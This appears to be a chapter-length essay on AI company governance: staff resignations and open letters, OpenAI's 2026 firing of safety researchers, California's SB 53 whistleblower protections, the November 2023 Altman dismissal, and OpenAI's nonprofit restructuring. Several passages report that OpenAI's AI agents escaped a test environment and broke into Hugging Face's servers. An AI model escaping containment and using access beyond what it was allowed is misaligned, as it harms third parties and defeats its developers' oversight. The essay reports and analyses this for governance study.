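After journalists published the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former staff that it would release them from the agreements and not take back their vested shares. This is one of the clearest cases of criticism changing an AI developer's behaviour. But OpenAI probably gave up little. The change delayed no product, and every employee with shares had a personal interest in it. OpenAI's ordinary confidentiality rules stayed in place.

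In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to abandon non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did little to help them because it protects people who report crimes, and the dangers they feared weren't illegal. California made some of these requests law in 2025.

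Leaving gave some of these people more voice. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he had resigned partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Hirschman had allowed that someone who can't escape an organisation's effects by leaving may resign in protest and fight it from outside.

### One researcher leaves and another stays

Coxon, who was 27 and worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing towards self-improving AI systems and "gambling with our lives". Mills reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

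He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of what a well-informed employee feared, not of misconduct.

The next day Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan for getting AI systems to reliably do what people want once they are far more capable than people.

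Hubinger's position looks like the one Hirschman warned about, in which growing danger becomes a reason to stay. Unlike the Vietnam officials, he told the public what he thought, which makes it harder for his colleagues to ignore him. Stanciuc suggests that the difference between the two researchers was whether they accepted the common industry argument that a less careful company will get ahead if a careful one stops.

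A good deal happened in the weeks that followed:

- Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic like that of an employee. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that Altman made the same commitment and that Hassabis called the direction right.
- Three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).
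- Coxon and other former insiders testified to the New York City Council in October. The companies' representatives couldn't tell the council how big the risk was, Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports.

It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR reports that the attack contributed to Coxon's resignation, and it would have put pressure on the chief executives even if he had stayed. The promises were also limited. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that at most AI developers an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, published in October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) expected none of the federal AI bills to pass that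 year.

Safety researchers still disagree about whether to work at these companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published an article in October 2026 telling people who put safety first to leave them. David Robinson, of OpenAI's safety team, resigned the same month and wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, left a grant-maker in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), noting that he was speaking only for himself but had shown the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Hirschman's examples suggest that Bengio's advice would work best if many people followed it at once and said why. If they left quietly, one at a time, the companies would mostly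 just lose their internal critics.

### Speaking up from inside in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement about slowing AI development, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

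OpenAI publicly supported the aim of the employees' open letter, saying that the world may one day need to pace the development of frontier models (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 2026). This was an easy success for staff voice, because the signatories asked the government to act and didn't ask any company to slow down alone. OpenAI did pause its own training that summer, but Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), so staff pressure probably wasn't the main cause.

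Soon afterwards, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's written account that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email, which the company had once given her access to for recruiting.

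The three fired safety researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, asking the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI told NPR that it agreed with their recommendations and had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying it cannot work "without a high degree of trust".

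Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. OpenAI says that the three dismissed employees each broke its rules more than once and that their conduct went beyond the work with METR. The three say that their dismissals have already made colleagues afraid to speak. A company can agree with every recommendation in a letter and still discourage others from writing one. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) concludes more broadly that AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

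### Whether deputies can restrain a chief executive

Staff can also restrain a chief executive without resigning or writing letters. *The Internal Governance of Firms* (2011), by the economists Viral Acharya, Stewart Myers and Raghuram Rajan, shows how this could work with no board or shareholders. The chief executive in their model will soon retire and cares only about what he can take out of the company before then. His subordinates expect to run it after him, so they care about what he leaves behind.

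Suppose a company earns $100 million this year if the chief executive's deputies work hard and $50 million if they do the minimum. Keeping the company healthy for the future costs $30 million, and the chief executive can keep whatever is left. If he invests nothing, the deputies see that they have no future there and do the minimum, so he gets $50 million. If he invests the $30 million, they work hard and he gets $70 million, so even a purely selfish chief executive would invest.

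The deputies have this power only if he needs them. If the company could earn $80 million while they did the minimum, he would invest nothing and keep the money. Acharya, Myers and Rajan also find that outside owners can improve matters even if they are crude and badly informed. This is mildly encouraging for guardian bodies, which usually know much less than the executives.

No AI developer offers a clear example of this kind of discipline over safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back a chief executive, not to restrain one. The senior researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are the kind of deputies the model describes, but their chief executives largely agreed with them. Google is the nearest case. In 2018 several thousand employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen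 resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. In 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI made a similar case, urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the two companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

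The mechanism is probably weak at AI developers. It depends on subordinates who look further ahead than the chief executive, but Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg are in their early forties and may well stay for decades, while many of their researchers will probably move to a competitor within a few years. Deputies who do look ahead may also want a larger company more than a safer one, especially if they own shares in it.

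Automation could remove the rest of their power. Kokotajlo told the senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that people there may end up like a board of directors overseeing a company made up entirely of AI systems. In the example above, the amount the company could earn without its deputies' effort would then rise from $50 million towards $100 million. The chief executive would need the deputies less each year, and the deputies would understand less of what was going on.

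### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects employees who reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The dangers it lists include an AI system evading its developer's control.

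The act answers the main complaint in the 2024 open letter because it protects reports of dangers that aren't illegal. It also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This could matter a great deal in disputes like OpenAI's, where employer and employee give different reasons. Sayidali and colleagues describe another such dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like hers was retaliation.

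The law covers few people, though. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed it. The special protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or power to investigate.

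Coxon trained models and posted his warning on X, so he probably would not have counted as a covered employee, nor would his post have counted as a protected report. Korbak and Balesni probably were covered employees, but METR is a private organisation, so reports to it are probably not protected. Staff outside safety teams can still use California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a crime or a breach of regulations, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

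Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates and tell their officers and directors about reports at least quarterly. For a board that usually hears only what executives choose to tell it, this could be the act's most useful provision. But it doesn't require anyone to tell Anthropic's trustees, who are not directors.

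Other laws fill some of the gaps. New York protects employees, whatever their job, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or public body. In September 2026 its attorney general invited AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). British law, which covers most of Google DeepMind's London staff, protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, including disclosures to the press under strict conditions. Federal law protects employees of listed American companies who report fraud against shareholders. This could protect an Alphabet or Meta employee who reported that the company had misled investors about its safety work.

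Congress has not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI. The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, was still campaigning for the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act in October 2026. Some federal AI bills would override state laws, so a new federal act could, depending on its wording, leave AI workers with less protection than they have in California now.

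## The five days at OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had the job back and three of the four were leaving the board. This is the best-documented case of guardians using their formal authority over a frontier developer and losing. Much of the detail comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. The people involved testified under oath in 2025 and 2026, and the court released many of their private messages. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after a three-week trial. She had not been asked to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

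### Who held the legal power

The six-member board of OpenAI, Inc., a charity, governed all of OpenAI's activities, including its commercial subsidiary. Three members were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who held no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that the board didn't need anyone else's consent to fire Altman, even Microsoft's.

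Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Its contract gave it an effective veto over "major decisions". GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, lists mergers, dissolution, payments to partners and changes to the company's structure among these decisions, but not the choice of chief executive.

Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. It hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession, because most of the board had been friendly with Altman. If removal required a majority of all six members, all four votes for it were necessary.

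### What the directors say they were not told

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on Twitter. Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. According to GeekWire, Altman answered that he saw the release as a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been talking about a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the launch itself.

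Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, lists other subjects on which the directors thought Altman had lied or left things out, including OpenAI's safety processes and his stake in its start-up fund. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another warning sign for the board. McCauley told the court that the nonprofit structure could resist investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them (Piedmont Exedra).

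The conflict escalated in October 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner said in a 2024 podcast, reported by Fortune (2024), that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. The directors believed that he had misreported McCauley's view of whether Toner should go. Sutskever thought the paper was close to inappropriate for a director, and testified that he had at some point supported Toner's removal. Without her, Altman's critics would still have outnumbered him and Brockman by three to two, but one new director friendly to Altman would have produced a tie, which may be part of why the directors hurried.

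By then the independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence, and he had written a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He had got most or all of the memo's screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and didn't speak to the other colleagues whose experiences he described.

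Altman denies the charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and he regretted what he called misunderstandings (California Insider). Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati gave sworn accounts against him. Murati said he told one person one thing and the next person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). The four accounts are not all independent, because much of the memo came from Murati, but Toner and McCauley also had their own experiences to draw on.

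Sutskever's testimony against OpenAI's chief executive deserves some extra weight because he had a lot to lose by damaging the company, although he now runs a competitor, which could bias him against it. He estimated his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

### From Thursday night to Tuesday night

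All times in the table are Pacific. Most come from the court exhibits, and Monday's come from The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*.

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | The four directors sign the document that ends Altman's employment. They tell Murati that she will be interim chief executive. |
| Friday 17 November | Murati warns Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board tells Altman, at noon. The board publishes its statement immediately. By night Brockman, the research head Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers have resigned. |
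| Saturday 18 November | Microsoft's lawyers prepare a new subsidiary that could employ Altman. That day or the next, the directors discuss a merger with Anthropic. |
| Sunday 19 November | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, and says it stands by its decision. |
| Monday 20 November | Soon after midnight, the press reports that Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft. Before 7 a.m. it reports the staff's letter. |
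| Tuesday 21 November | Altman and the directors agree on a new board. OpenAI announces his return that night. |

OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for dismissing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors gave no examples. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he asked for specifics and never got a clear answer. He called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

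The directors' choice of Murati failed almost at once. According to Toner, Murati would serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and Murati didn't tell her staff that her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind". By Sunday Murati was exchanging dozens of texts with Altman about how he could return. In her deposition she stood by her criticisms of him, but said they concerned management.

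Meanwhile the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, testified that the other directors were much more supportive and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner publicly disputed this account, according to Marketing AI Institute. Both sides agree that the talks ended without a deal. Sutskever recalled only that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles. One was presumably Microsoft's veto over mergers.

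Microsoft's offer took shape on Saturday evening, when its president, Brad Smith, reported that the papers for the new subsidiary were ready to file on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, puts the offer at up to $29 billion. Microsoft would have had to pay only if the staff had joined. Its $25 billion estimate works out to about $32 million for each of roughly 770 employees. That total is nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, but Smith had told Microsoft's board in January 2023 that it could expect a $92 billion return on that investment (GeekWire).

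In their letter, the staff threatened to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The Decoder (2023) first reported that about 650 of 770 employees (84 per cent) had signed, and later 730 (95 per cent). Field puts the eventual total at more than 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in it.

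The staff also had money at risk. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and nobody had yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was still preparing to buy, but on the assumption that he would return.

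### The new directors and the outside review

The board held out at first after the letter arrived. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) quotes an internal memo telling employees that talks would resume the next morning. D'Angelo did much of the negotiating. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Two outsiders joined him, software executive Bret Taylor as chair and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board and accepted an investigation into his dismissal.

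Altman had first asked Nadella, Smith and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, about possible directors in a text thread, and they suggested some people and objected to others. Nadella testified that he opposed Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors (GeekWire). Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined a few months later. Smith objected to Summers, calling him too mercurial, but Summers was appointed anyway. Altman was unhappy with the deal, writing, "it's bullshit but i want to save this."

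Nadella said that he had never demanded Altman's return, that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and that Altman had started this exchange. Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof that Microsoft controlled who sat on a charity's board. Nadella's account fits the texts, since Altman did ask and Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. But the old directors weren't in the thread, so they couldn't see how much an investor had shaped Altman's proposals.

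None of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. He testified that he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who left. Microsoft also gained a board observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 because it was confident in OpenAI's direction (Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024)).

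In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings:

- The old board's public statement accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The cause was a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not concern about product safety, the pace of development, finances or what OpenAI had told investors and customers.
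- The directors acted within their broad discretion, but on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.
- They expected to ease the company's management problems and didn't foresee that they would destabilise it.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman regained his board seat, and three new directors joined, including Desmond-Hellmann.

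The WilmerHale review deserves weight because it drew on a large amount of evidence, and because it criticised the old board while confirming that the directors meant what they said. But the committee that commissioned it belonged to a board whose members Altman had helped to choose. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale judged particular allegations. The finding that the conduct did not *mandate* removal is also limited, because a board can replace a chief executive without proving that it had no alternative.

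Safety was still part of the dispute, although the directors weren't trying to stop the release of a dangerous model. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI, and McCauley worried about weak oversight just as the stakes for safety were rising. A board that can't trust what it is told about safety can't oversee it properly, even if no one has identified an unsafe product.

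### Which pressures the board could not withstand

Earlier chapters described several ways guardians can lose control: executives know more than the guardians do, executives become hard to replace, staff threaten to leave, staff and managers take the same side, and investors and partners apply pressure. All of these happened at OpenAI, but it is harder to tell whether Altman would have stayed out if one of them had been missing.

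One case can't settle with certainty why the board lost, because the pressures on it arrived within hours of one another and pushed in the same direction. People also study this case because the board lost so dramatically, so it can't show how often boards lose such disputes. But the participants wrote to each other constantly, so the order of events is unusually clear, and that order rules out some explanations.

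The directors' main complaint was that Altman withheld information from them, and they probably would not have dismissed him otherwise. Their lack of information also shaped how they dismissed him. They couldn't question many people without alerting Altman, so they relied heavily on screenshots from one executive, Mira Murati, and moved fast. After the dismissal, they couldn't easily make their case in public because their best evidence would have exposed Murati, whom they had just put in charge.

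It is less clear that better evidence would have saved the directors. On Sunday night Murati told Altman that they had taken her through all their reasons, and she still wanted him back. Many of the allegations have become public since 2024, and Altman remains chief executive. But employees who learn of the allegations in 2026 have much less reason to act than they would have had that weekend.

Altman didn't run OpenAI's research. The board's statement said that Murati already led research, product and safety, which is presumably why the directors expected a smooth handover. Altman's value to OpenAI lay mostly in other people's loyalty to him. Murati testified, for example, that Altman had told her the company had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing, so even a senior executive learned from him what the main investor wanted. Nadella told Bloomberg that Altman was "working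 with Microsoft" wherever he was.

If the staff and Microsoft had accepted a successor, OpenAI could probably have carried on without Altman. His importance strengthened the other pressures on the board but wasn't a separate reason for it to yield.

The resignations on Friday came before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Scott told colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign. The board still held out through Sunday and appointed Shear. Overnight, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the directors the staff's letter. She replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

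On Monday morning her tone changed. She told Scott that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed. Asked at the trial why he had reversed himself, Sutskever said he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra (2026)).

The staff's threat to leave could work only on directors who thought the company's survival mattered more than Altman's removal. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. He disagreed. If his account is right, the threat swayed him but had little effect on her. It is unclear what finally persuaded Toner and McCauley, but by Tuesday they had lost the support of their chief scientist, their first interim chief executive and nearly the whole staff. It is hard to see why directors with a clear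 legal right to keep Shear would have replaced themselves if the staff had not threatened to leave.

Staff and management were on the same side. Altman's question about the letter shows that he knew of it before the directors received it and had some say in when they would. McCauley testified that she had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The letter wasn't a purely spontaneous revolt, though the employees who signed it may still have meant it.

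Murati's position is the strongest reason to think that this alliance was needed. She could have told the staff that she shared the directors' concerns, and they would have heard it from a manager they knew rather than from outsiders who had just dismissed their boss. Toner has an obvious interest in blaming her. The directors had given Murati less than a day to prepare, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. Still, if Murati and Sutskever had both publicly explained the decision, the staff would have had at least two senior people to side with.

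**Investors and partners.** Microsoft had no vote on Altman's job, so its influence came from what it could offer. Employees who resigned on Friday night faced an uncertain future, but by Monday Microsoft was ready to hire everyone at OpenAI, and it had the money, the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

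Microsoft therefore made the staff's threat to leave much more believable, though it didn't create it, and this may have mattered more than anything it said to the directors. Without Microsoft, the staff might still have forced Altman's return by threatening to join a new company of his, but that company would have needed months to obtain chips, which would have given Shear time to talk to people. Thrive mattered less, because an investor who hasn't yet paid can only walk away. But its pending offer let every employee with shares work out how much money Altman's absence would cost them.

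### Whether the staff would have gone to Microsoft

The letter is weaker evidence of employees' intentions than the number of signatures suggests. In December 2023, current and former employees told Business Insider that few of them wanted to join Microsoft. They saw it as slow and bureaucratic, and moving there could have lost them the share sale (DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023)). One former employee called the threat a bluff, and others said they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech.

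These are anonymous, secondhand recollections from after the danger had passed, when people could easily claim they had been bluffing. Those involved took the threat seriously at the time. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella to publicly state his support for the team, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and xAI. Nadella's worst case was that everyone would go to competitors.

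Some researchers would probably have followed Altman anywhere, others would have taken jobs at rivals, and many would have waited to see what happened. Even these partial losses would have been enough to cripple OpenAI, since Pachocki and several other researchers had already gone. The directors didn't need to believe that all 730 signatories would leave. As in the invented example in the chapter on staff, if the harm from a mass departure would be four times the benefit of the dismissal, a one-in-five chance of it is reason enough to back down.

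### Other ways to explain the outcome

Many observers think the board lost because it acted clumsily, and the evidence for this is strong. WilmerHale criticised the hurried process, and Sutskever said under oath that it was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors gave OpenAI's largest investor a few minutes' warning and the staff almost no explanation. In their letter, the staff attacked how the board had dismissed Altman and complained that it had then replaced Murati as well.

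It would have helped if the directors had secured a successor who wanted the job, drafted an explanation they could publish and briefed Nadella earlier. But each step would have meant telling more people in advance, and Sutskever believed that Altman would stop the process if he found out. A board in that position has to choose between a secret dismissal that few people will understand and an open inquiry that the chief executive can fight. The directors could have reduced the problem by starting months earlier, for example with a formal review of whether the board was getting the information it needed, which they could have justified without proposing to dismiss anyone.

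SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees' stakes were about to be worth $10 million or more each. That gave them good reason to want the old arrangement back, whatever they thought of Altman's honesty. It also explains why they preferred his return to taking jobs at Microsoft. Money is a weaker explanation for the resignations on Friday night, because Brockman, Pachocki and the others who resigned then put large stakes at risk before anyone had promised to make up the loss.

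Hundreds of employees posted hearts for Altman online, with the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Many of them surely believed it, and had worked with him through a very successful year. Some of that support was probably based on incomplete information, since the staff hadn't seen any of the memo and Murati hadn't told them about her part in it. Loyalty and money would both have led employees to sign the letter, so the signatures don't show how much each contributed. A vote at a company where nobody had shares for sale would be a better test, but there is no such case among the leading developers.

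The directors may have been wrong about Altman. Scott told colleagues on the Sunday that, as far as Microsoft understood it, Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with his boss (Internal Tech Emails (2026)). Nadella suggested that jealousy might have played a part. Sutskever has since admitted that some of what he thought he knew about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review was second-hand. He said such information should lead to further investigation, but the board did not investigate further.

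This explanation has to account for how consistently the people closest to Altman distrusted him. Murati had written down complaints about his management in September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, and apparently shared them with him. An error about the facts also would not explain the speed of the reversal. Most employees and investors demanded Altman's return without knowing the evidence, so they would probably have done the same if the memo had been entirely accurate.

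## OpenAI's nonprofit after 2023: what it kept and what it gave up

When Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, its nonprofit still had all its legal powers from the week before, including the power to dismiss him again. But different people now held those powers, and they had gained their board seats through a settlement he helped negotiate. Over the next two years, OpenAI's leaders tried to end the nonprofit's control of the business, met resistance from two state attorneys general, and accepted a narrower form of nonprofit control.

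### What the nonprofit had to lose

OpenAI offered investors unusual terms when it set up its commercial arm in 2019. The arm had to put the charitable mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Their returns were capped, at 100 times the original stake for the earliest investors, and any profit beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI also reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence did not cover it.

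During 2024 and early 2025, the board that inherited these rights gained Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor; and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Only Kolter did research on AI safety. The Harvard Law Review's chapter on AI companies, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, describes the old board's replacements as coming mostly from "the heights of government and the tech sector". The change in membership was enough to make the nonprofit easier for investors to work with, even without a change to its rules.

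### The plan to give up control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned some shares and spent the proceeds on health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

Investors had already made their money depend on a restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who, according to press reports, could ask for it back if the conversion didn't happen within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. None of these investors had a vote on the nonprofit's board, but any director who opposed a restructuring would have put up to $26.6 billion at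 risk. The nonprofit itself had started 2025 with about $14 million in hand, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

OpenAI argued for the plan on the grounds that donations and investment with capped profits could not pay for AGI. That is probably true of a company trying to keep up with Google, but it doesn't mean the nonprofit had to lose control. Investors later accepted a deal in which the nonprofit kept control, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December 2025.

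Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that control was an asset, so the nonprofit should receive a premium for giving it up. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Press reports at the time put the nonprofit's share under OpenAI's plan at about $30 billion. The board refused the offer. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Such rights can protect a mission from a bidder, but they also protect the sitting directors.

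### Why the attorneys general could insist

A charity for "all of humanity" has no members who can sue, but under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the terms. She worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

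Several groups urged them to refuse. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, published in April 2025 by a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. On that view, keeping control was part of the nonprofit's duty to the public, and no amount of money could make up for losing it.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The coalition was not satisfied, because directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. It asked in a follow-up letter for a duty to put the mission first. *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, also urged the two officials to reject the revised plan. In a 15 May letter to Bonta defending the plan, OpenAI's lawyers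 wrote that the company "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" (OpenAI). Jill Horwitz, a nonprofit-law scholar who has written about OpenAI with Chan Loui and Ellen Aprill, told the Associated Press that the charitable purpose must take priority when it conflicts with a commercial one. She thought the responsibility for ensuring this fell first to the board, then to regulators and the courts.

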